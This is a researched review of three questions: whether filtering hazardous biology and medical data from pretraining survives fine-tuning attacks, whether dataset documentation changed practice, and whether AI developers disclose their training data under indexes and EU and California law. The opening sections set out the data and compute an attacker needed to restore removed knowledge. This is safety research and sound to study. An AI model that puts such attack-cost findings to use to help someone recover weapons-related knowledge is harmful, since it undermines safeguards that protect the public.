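The amount of training that filtering withstood ranges from 0.10 million tokens to more than 305 million, but the studies measured quite different things.

| Study | Removed subject | Largest model | What counted as recovery | Training that filtering alone withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Answering exam questions as well as the unfiltered model | Not fully recovered after 305 million tokens |
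| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Predicting new viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model | Recovered within 1.4 billion tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Predicting new medical articles as well as the unfiltered model | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens |

How the two language-model studies measured recovery probably explains much of the difference between their results. Glarou and Jaggi gave extra training on PubMed to the filtered model but not to the unfiltered one, which had learned from web pages. The filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning how journal articles are written. A novel's length of text can teach a model the style and common vocabulary of medical research, but not much medicine. Roland and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including ordinary scientific papers in every model's training data, so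 that differences in performance would reflect knowledge of the subject rather than the format.

Glarou and Jaggi's method could therefore make filtering look weaker than it is. But the multiple-choice exam in *Deep Ignorance* could make filtering look stronger than it is, because a model might become more useful to an attacker without scoring higher. Researchers would have to retrain the same models and track both measures to separate the two effects.

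The strength of the attack also matters. Glarou and Jaggi chose the fine-tuning settings that restored each model fastest. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attack as well as they could but warned that a different attack might work better, and Rosati and colleagues' results support that warning.

The protein study is harder to compare with the others. Each of its tokens is a single amino acid, so 1.4 billion tokens of protein data are not equivalent to 1.4 billion tokens of text. Maiwald and colleagues also removed a more clearly defined subject, since databases record which proteins come from viruses, while a filter for biology papers can only estimate each document's topic.

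### Does filtering last longer in larger models?

In three of the four studies that compared model sizes, filtering did more damage to the removed ability in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, Maiwald and colleagues for viral proteins, and Roland and colleagues in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In the fourth study, by Glarou and Jaggi, filtering out whole documents raised the models' loss on medical questions by about the same amount at every size. Even where the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size, it does not necessarily take longer to close.

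Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more computing in larger models. It needed about 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. However, a larger model uses more computing for every token it reads:

computing = tokens read × computing per token

A 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as a 650-million-parameter model. Total computation rose by a factor of between 3 and 6 from the smaller size to the larger, so the larger model may not have needed more data. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, total computation rose at least ninefold while the model grew only fourfold, so the amount of data must also have risen.

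Glarou and Jaggi's figures for document filtering follow the same pattern. As the models became nine times larger, the number of tokens fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, but the computing needed would have risen about sevenfold.

Maiwald and colleagues say that the share of pretraining data needed for recovery grew with model size, contrary to Rathi and Radford's finding for language models. Part of this disagreement may arise because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text. In Rathi and Radford's setup, a fixed amount of medical text would be a smaller share of a larger model's training.

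Whether filtering becomes more durable as models grow therefore depends on whether the attacker is short of money or data. An attacker short of money has to pay more to attack a larger model, though the price stayed under $80 in the protein study. For an attacker short of data, a larger model may be no harder to attack unless the developer also uses something like suppression. With suppression, the number of tokens needed rose more than fivefold across the model sizes tested. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but none of these studies tested models close to the size of the leading commercial systems.

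### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

Attackers may not need to supply the missing knowledge if a model can infer it from the text that remains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". Afterwards, the model could often say that the place was Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

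Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the clues are spread through the training data and don't appear in the prompt. The team also tried four other tasks. Models trained only on the results of coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write the function that connected them. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning, so the models probably made the inference during training rather than when they answered.

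The ability was unreliable. The models failed to learn some functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the team tried with both, which suggests that filtering may become harder as models improve.

Later work extended the finding to other kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to make consistently risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to make sense of examples they see later.

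These experiments are very different from a filtered model working out how to make a weapon. Treutlein and colleagues gave their model about 5,000 training examples for each city, all pointing to the same answer, and the model already knew a lot about Paris. Real training data would hold scattered hints about a removed subject among billions of unrelated documents, and some of the removed knowledge would concern complicated laboratory work rather than a single name.

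The filtering experiments give some direct evidence. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained on plenty of ordinary biology and still scored near chance when the answer options were hidden. In the protein study, removing some virus families from the training data did little harm to the models' predictions for other families, and models needed data on a particular family to predict it well.

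However, larger protein models did learn something about viruses from other proteins. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The uncertainty is large, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%, but the result suggests that filtering delays some of the learning rather than preventing it. Casper and colleagues still list it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a realistic filter has let through.

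## Did documentation change how datasets are made and used?

In 2018, several groups of researchers proposed standardized documentation for datasets, hoping to keep unsuitable or biased data out of products.

### What the proposers expected

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. It proposed that the makers of every dataset answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who will distribute and maintain it. The questions include whether the people in the data consented and whether there are tasks nobody should use the dataset for.

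Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about two years, partly by trying them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were mixed in with the others, so the researchers dropped the separate section for them. On lawyers' advice, the researchers also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts relevant to compliance.

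Data statements are a narrower proposal for collections of speech and writing. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) asked dataset makers to describe whose language a dataset contains, which variety it is, and who labelled it. Every paper using the dataset would include a summary of 60 to 100 words. Bender and Friedman estimated that the full statement would take two to three hours to write once the maker had the information.

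A third proposal, the Dataset Nutrition Label, was named after food labels. According to Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, its proposers thought it could help engineers check for problems while still building a model.

All of these proposals depend on roughly the same sequence of events:

1. Makers think harder about a dataset because they have to describe it, and perhaps change how they collect it.
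2. Users read the description.
3. Users pick data that suits their purpose, or correct for its faults.
4. Makers see which groups or subjects the existing datasets leave out, and collect better ones.

Bender and Friedman illustrated the middle steps with an invented case. An American university builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system fails because the component that identifies a tweet's language learned only from edited American and British English, so it discards most of the local tweets as "not English". If the component had come with a data statement, the hospital's staff could have seen the mismatch before they installed the system.

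VentureBeat made a bolder claim for datasheets than the researchers did, in a 2018 article titled *Datasheets could be the solution to biased AI*. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias or other harms, because makers can't foresee every use of a dataset and often lack the demographic information needed to find its biases.

### What makers write down and what they leave blank

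The largest survey of whether datasets are documented covers Hugging Face, which gives its users a template for a dataset card. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. About 58% had a file for the card, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had any documentation in their cards.

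However, those 7,433 datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads, so a typical user was much more likely to encounter a documented dataset than the share of datasets that were documented suggests. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had all five main sections of the template filled in, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

Description and structure took up about 70% of the text in the popular cards, while the section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up 2.1%. The software looked for the template's exact section titles, so it would have missed a discussion of bias under another heading. But it also counted a section as complete if it had any content, which may make the cards look more complete than they are.

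Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked individual facts instead of sections. This is a preprint of a 2023 conference paper, so its data are older than the 2025 date suggests. They took 25 popular datasets from each of four sites (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository) and read each dataset's download page. Most of their checklist came from the datasheet questions.

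| What the download page covers | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| What each item in the dataset represents | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Whether the people in the data consented | 5% of those about people |
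| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Only 38 of the 100 datasets were about people, and only two of those (5%) covered consent. Makers mostly documented what helps someone start using a dataset and left out what might make them reconsider.

Some of these gaps are unsurprising. None of the OpenML or UC Irvine datasets had changed since the start of 2021, and many probably predate datasheets. A research paper about a dataset may also contain details missing from the download page, but people downloading the data won't see them there.

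The information dataset makers provide depends heavily on what the hosting site asks for. Links to papers or systems that use the data appeared for 92% of the Hugging Face datasets and all the UC Irvine ones, but for none on Kaggle or OpenML. Rondina and colleagues attribute these differences to the metadata fields each site provides. If they are right, a site could improve documentation quickly by adding a field for consent or unsuitable uses, though this wouldn't ensure honest or thoughtful answers.

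Research papers had similar gaps. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They judged that most of the papers they assessed managed label quality well, but rated 30% as subpar. Papers often failed to report who had labelled the data and how, the kind of information Bender and Friedman had asked for.

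None of these surveys compares documentation before and after 2018, so they can't show how much the proposals improved it. Bender and Friedman cite two surveys, of conferences in 2009 and 2015, that give a rough idea of how poor documentation was earlier. In them, between 33% and 81% of papers on language technology didn't name the language they had studied.

### Did writing make the makers think?

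Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because the effort of answering the questions was meant to prompt reflection. Two of them later helped run a study that gives some reason to doubt that it does. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, interviewed 14 people who worked on machine learning at one large technology company, had them answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and then interviewed them again.

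The participants thought documentation was useful, mainly for finding datasets and for helping colleagues get started with them. But they didn't connect the documentation questions with the harms a dataset might cause. They cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset for a given use than about whether anyone ought to use it that way. They also struggled to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know, and they wanted as much automation as possible.

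Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as a test of datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once in a Word document, whereas Gebru and colleagues intended dataset makers to adapt the questions and read many of them before collecting any data. Someone who first sees a question about consent after the data is in use can hardly go back and ask for consent. The study is still good evidence that people can answer the questions without the reflection the questions were meant to prompt.

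One explanation is that reflection has to come before documentation, rather than result from it. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, call reflection on the social and intellectual factors behind a dataset a precondition for documenting it. On that view, makers who already think about these factors will write useful datasheets, while others will treat them as a formality.

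Software can count the items in a dataset and keep the figures up to date, which would fill many blanks in a dataset's documentation with little effort. But it can't answer on its own the questions that matter most for safety, such as why the makers left some people out. Automating the easy parts may give makers more time for the hard ones, or it may lead them to stop thinking about documentation at all. Heger and colleagues suggest combining automation with more explicit prompts to reflect and clearer guidance on how a dataset's features could cause harm.

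### What happened when engineers had a datasheet

Boyd's dissertation contains the most direct test of whether users read datasheets and notice more because of them. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students an ethically dubious task and asked them to think aloud while they worked for about 25 minutes. In the task, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to recognise repeat offenders on its security cameras and eventually to predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd chose the 171 photographs in the sample of training data so that 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

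She randomly assigned 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. According to the datasheet, the website the photographs supposedly came from had mostly white and male users, and the people pictured may not have agreed to the use of their images.

| | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 12 |
| Raised an ethical problem unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| Raised one only in the interview afterwards | 3 | 8 |
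| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without encouragement, although some complained about its length. The one who didn't was the only participant who mentioned no ethical problem, even when Boyd asked directly.

The difference in the second row is in the expected direction, but the experiment is too small to show whether the datasheet caused it. If the same 11 people would have spoken up with or without the datasheet, random assignment would put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when bias in policing was on many people's minds. That could have made participants in both groups quicker to see the problem.

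The participants' comments are more persuasive than the count. Four of the seven first raised a problem while reading the datasheet. Another at first dismissed most of the datasheet as irrelevant to the task, but began to feel uncomfortable about using the photographs after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in them.

A datasheet can also reassure people. Another participant took its existence as a hint that somebody had already raised the ethical concerns. This participant still read it critically, but a less careful reader might not have.

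Boyd wrote this datasheet herself to be candid about consent and about who was missing from the data. Among the popular datasets that Rondina and colleagues checked, only two out of 38 covered consent and only two out of 100 named uses to avoid. The experiment therefore suggests what a good datasheet might achieve, though users rarely seem to get one, judging by the surveys.

### From noticing a problem to using different data

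Engineers who noticed a problem with the data didn't always agree on what to do about it. One engineer with a datasheet still thought that falsely accusing some shoppers was better than missing thieves. Several wanted to fix the imbalance but disagreed about the goal, such as whether the photographs should match the shops' customers or represent every group equally. Two considered artificially darkening the skin in the existing pictures, but one of them then rejected the idea.

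All four participants who suggested finding a different dataset had the datasheet. Chance alone would produce that split about 4% of the time. But Boyd could have compared several outcomes, so this result is less convincing than if she had predicted it. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether, a more drastic response than replacing the data. None of this shows whether an engineer under commercial pressure would abandon a dataset that was free and ready to use.

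Yang and colleagues found that documented datasets made up less than a third of those on Hugging Face but got nearly all the downloads. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that users prefer documented data. Makers who expect many users have more reason to write a card, and a popular dataset attracts questions that may prompt its makers to write one. A fairer test would add cards to randomly chosen datasets and see whether their downloads change. Even then, more downloads would only show that users like documentation. To find out whether cards help users choose better, researchers would have to check whether fewer people use a dataset for tasks its card warns against, and so few cards contain a warning that there would be little to measure.

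Some users do want this information when choosing a dataset. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the Docs*, interviewed 13 people who work with recordings of speech or similar data. One said that a system needs a balanced set of speakers, and that finding out who speaks in a dataset can mean searching it thoroughly, sometimes without success. Reid and Williams also examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. They called current practice "inchoate, inadequate and incommensurate", because makers described their datasets so differently that users could not easily compare them.

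That last problem also affects the final step, in which researchers identify the field's gaps and fill them. Bender and Friedman imagined a project that would compare thousands of data statements with surveys of the world's languages to find which communities the field was neglecting. Nobody can do this if the statements don't exist or don't describe speakers in comparable terms.

### What did change

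Documentation is at least widely accepted in principle. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), people in the field widely regard datasheets and model cards (similar documents for models) as best practice. Within about three years of the first draft of the datasheets paper, Gebru and colleagues reported that researchers were publishing datasheets with their datasets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying them internally. The makers of the Dataset Nutrition Label adopted some of the same questions. Hugging Face built a template into its site, so many people who may never have read the original papers now write dataset cards.

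Klie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a growing number of conferences on machine learning and language technology were adopting checklists, mainly to help others reproduce model training. Bender and Friedman had proposed that conferences first stop counting data statements against page limits, and only later require short ones.

Bender and Friedman were cautious because they could see how a strict rule might fail. In one of their imagined futures, the main association for language technology proposes in 2026 to make data statements compulsory, and adopts a standard in 2028. The rule brings real benefits, but conferences start rejecting papers from poorly represented regions because the statements are missing or incomplete. Other researchers stop making new datasets and reuse old ones, whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman described such scenarios as plausible but not predictive.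 Compulsory documentation does have this weakness, because copying a form is much easier than thinking about the answers.

Bender and Friedman took encouragement from medicine, where 70 journals had endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials. Those endorsements took a long time, since CONSORT's development began in 1993, while the surveys of dataset documentation describe practice only about five years after the first proposals. Bender and Friedman don't seem to have expected data statements to be adopted without further effort. In a later paper, *Data Statements from Technical Concept to Community Practice*, they and Angelina McMillan-Major worked on improving the data statement and encouraging people to use it.

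### Was documentation ever meant to change conduct by itself?

Defenders of documentation can reply that many of these tests set too high a standard. Bender and Friedman called data statements "critical enabling infrastructure" and compared them to making workplace technology accessible to disabled people. Accessible technology doesn't guarantee anyone a job, but people who need it have no chance without it. Similarly, a data statement doesn't remove bias, but it makes bias much easier to find and argue about. Reid and Williams also argue that documenting voice data helps only if it leads someone to rebalance the data or gather more.

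This is a fair account of what the proposers wrote, so a biased system trained on a well-documented dataset does not prove them wrong. But they promised more than access to information. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to reflect on how they collect data and perhaps change it, and Bender and Friedman expected data statements to help reduce exclusion and bias.

The stronger claim, that documentation changes which data people collect and what they do with it, is therefore unsettled. Boyd's experiment gives some evidence that documentation affects dataset users. The interviews by Heger and colleagues are evidence against an effect on dataset makers, but they involved one company and an artificial exercise. Neither study followed a dataset through several years of use, which would be necessary to see whether a datasheet changed anyone's choices.

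The weak form is that developers routinely publish such accounts and that readers learn things from them they could not otherwise find out. The first part held for the most downloaded datasets, but not for most datasets on Hugging Face. The second held for basic facts about contents and purpose, but mostly failed for consent, ethical review and unsuitable uses. Those gaps are more serious under the argument from scrutiny, because outsiders need that information to hold a maker to account.

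Outsiders can sometimes study a dataset without documentation. Birhane and colleagues could measure the hateful captions in LAION's image datasets by sampling the captions, because LAION had published them. When a company keeps its training data private, its own account may be the only information outsiders have about that data.

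## Do AI developers now say what their models were trained on?

The developers of the largest models keep their training data private, and they described it in much less detail in 2023 than in 2020. Since then, researchers have tried to get them to disclose more through a public ranking, and governments have tried to do the same with laws.

### What OpenAI stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model family behind the first version of ChatGPT, included a table listing five sources of training data, the number of tokens in each, and each source's share of the training mix. A filtered version of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, made up 60%. Pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. But OpenAI called the book collections Books1 and Books2 and never identified them.

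OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained no such table. The company withheld the model's size, how it built the dataset and how much computing it used, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. In *How the EU AI Act Can Increase Transparency Around AI Training Data*, Warso and Gahntz (2024) use the two releases to illustrate a wider change, in which leading companies gave up transparency to gain an edge over their rivals.

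Copyright is a third likely reason, though not one OpenAI gave. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, and mentions that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A list of sources like GPT-3's would give a copyright holder evidence, but it's hard to see how it would help anyone cause a disaster. Competition and legal risk therefore probably explain why developers don't list their sources better than safety does.

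### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Developers earn one point for disclosing the size of their training data and another for disclosing their five largest sources of licensed data. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any disagreements. The developer can then contest the result or publish more information. In the 2025 edition, this raised scores by almost ten points on average.

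Since 2025, a company can earn some points without making the requested information public, either by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | 58 |
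| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies, public documents for the other 6 | 41 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* took the first rise as a sign that greater transparency was feasible and that the Index was helping to bring it about. Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 fall as a reversal of that progress. Both changes are hard to interpret because the method changed each time. In 2024 companies could earn points by including new information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and added 55 new ones.

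Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing its model had taken but stopped doing so in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gained points under the same stricter rules.

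AI developers have consistently disclosed little about their training data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave companies an average score of 20% on data and 17% on the people who produce and label it. In 2025 the average was 31% for how companies acquire data and 15% for its properties, such as its size, its mix of languages and whether any outsider can inspect it. IBM scored 100% on both, and without it the averages drop to 25% and 8%. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero on the properties of their data.

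IBM's result is good evidence that a developer can describe its data in detail if it wants to. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. But business customers may value this openness more than users of a free chatbot do, so IBM's example gives its larger competitors little reason to do the same.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The main aim is to help people, such as authors who suspect that a company used their books, enforce their rights. Safety researchers may benefit too, but lawmakers did not design the summary for them.

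Developers have to follow a six-page template that the European Commission published in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three parts:

1. General information covers the developer, the model, and the kinds and rough quantities of data.
2. The list of sources covers public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, data from users, text or images made by AI, and anything else.
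3. The part on processing covers how the developer respected website owners who had opted out, and how it removed illegal content.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has developers report the quantity of their training data by ticking one of three boxes. For text, the boxes are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The template also requires less detail about licensed data, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out. The Commission calls these requirements a "common minimal baseline", and developers are free to disclose more.

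Developers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce this or impose fines until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duty began, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Developers who publish a model's weights under an open licence are not exempt.

### A year of missing summaries

For most of the first year, the largest developers did not comply. Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 and found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty began and Google released Gemini 3 in November, each with only a very brief description of the training data. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they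 were still working out what the rules required.

The training-data summaries that did exist came mostly from small teams. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small open-source projects can write a summary, rich laboratories can too. That answers any objection about effort but not one about legal risk, because a project trained on well-known public datasets risks less by naming them.

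OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, days before enforcement began. Both are marked as first versions. The law had already required such summaries for a year, so the timing suggests that OpenAI published them because it could soon be fined.

### How much can a reader learn from a summary?

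OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on time, dated the day before the model reached the European market. It has seven pages, and OpenAI filled in nearly every field. Some of the answers are informative:

- OpenAI trained the model partly on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings.
- It also used material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and by other models that it doesn't name.
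- The newest data dates from August 2026.

The answers about sources are much vaguer. OpenAI named only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and didn't say which version it used, although new ones come out regularly. Instead of the most important websites it collected from, which the template requested, OpenAI listed categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". When asked whether it had bought licences from copyright holders, it ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, and explained that it enters into broad partnerships. It said its data collection from websites began in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so the earliest material probably came from someone else's archive.

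The boxes for quantity don't help much either. OpenAI ticked the highest box for each of text, images, audio and video. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it pretrained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. It would tick the same box for text, as would a developer that used ten times as much.

A much smaller project, the open collaboration SpeakLeash, published a training data summary for Bielik v3 11B Instruct, a Mistral model that it had trained further. Blankvoort and colleagues report that SpeakLeash used an optional field to say that the data centres on Polish and EU legal and administrative material and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. The equivalent field for Astra is less specific, mentioning "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of official EU languages. However, SpeakLeash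 had a far smaller dataset to describe, and for its public datasets it referred readers to research papers instead of listing the details.

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper is perhaps a fairer comparison, because it shows what the company was once willing to publish. It includes how much each source contributed. The Astra summary leaves that out, but it covers user data and AI-made data, which the GPT-3 table did not include.

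### Grades, missing summaries and enforcement

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers behind the January study work, grades every summary it can find. It breaks the template into 242 checks and combines the results into two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness to someone who wants to act on the information. In early December 2026, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed Bielik with a B+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, and Astra with a C+ and a D+.

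| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

These grades are judgements by researchers who want more disclosure. In the January study, one person scored each summary and another checked the result, so nobody tested whether two people working separately would agree. The researchers also counted optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who filled them in, so a C doesn't mean that a summary breaks the law. A high grade can also be misleading. For example, Bria AI, an image company, got a B+ and an A in January partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template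 requires little information about such data.

AI Accountability Lab's specific complaints are more persuasive than its grades, because anyone can check them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in the first week of enforcement, reports that no developer had named the websites it collects from, though the summary template asks for them. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries did not identify the sites it had used. Summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

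The number of summaries has grown quickly since enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 in August and 80 by early December. But it also listed 46 models that it thought should have had a summary and didn't, up from about 20, so the share of models with one barely changed, from 66% to 63%. The lab's lists are preliminary, and it had become stricter about counting related models separately, so compliance may have improved more than these figures show. Chinese developers made the clearest progress. In August the lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, and by December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

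Official pressure probably contributed. On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks. They must supply a summary and explain how they follow copyright rules, and they risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in October, but it connects those replies to safety and security measures. The Commission had not named the companies, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

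This first round targeted companies that had published nothing. Whether vague summaries are good enough will depend on how the Commission interprets "sufficiently detailed". If it accepts categories in place of website names, other developers will have little reason to name the websites they used.

### California's version

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must cover about a dozen points, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of items, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it.

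The law is broader than the EU template in one respect that matters for safety, because developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. But a sentence or two could satisfy most of these points, and AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Even so, xAI sued in federal court just before the law took effect, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

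### What developers disclose about safety filtering

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers who filtered their training data for safety had not said what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. O'Brien and colleagues reported all three in their own study.

OpenAI answers none of the three questions in its summary for Astra. It says it filtered the text, audio and video for "quality and safety", but not which subjects it considered unsafe or how much it discarded. For illegal content, it lists measures its screening "may include", such as keyword rules and classifiers, so readers can't tell whether it used any particular one. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the template's optional field for other information about data processing, where it could have described its safety filters.

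The template is partly responsible, because it covers only illegal content and website owners' opt-outs. Virology papers are legal, so a developer could remove all of them from its data, or none, and fill in the template the same way. Some developers are also vague about plainly illegal material. In August, the AI Accountability Lab checked xAI's summary for Grok and found no mention of removing child sexual abuse material.

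Reflection was more open about Beam. It named the kinds of material it had removed and admitted that it had yet to add some of its filters. Its report has separate sections on how it selected web pages, code and scientific documents, and a long safety chapter covering biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The main safety result is that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures measure the finished model's behavior, so they don't show what knowledge it never acquired.

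A large developer has a reasonable excuse for not answering the last of the three questions as fully as O'Brien and colleagues did. They trained a second model without the filter for comparison, which would be extremely expensive for a model like Beam, with about 500 billion parameters. The other two questions are easier to answer. A developer already knows how many documents its filter discarded, and it could have people check a sample of them to estimate how many were harmless. It could publish both numbers without revealing its sources or helping an attacker.
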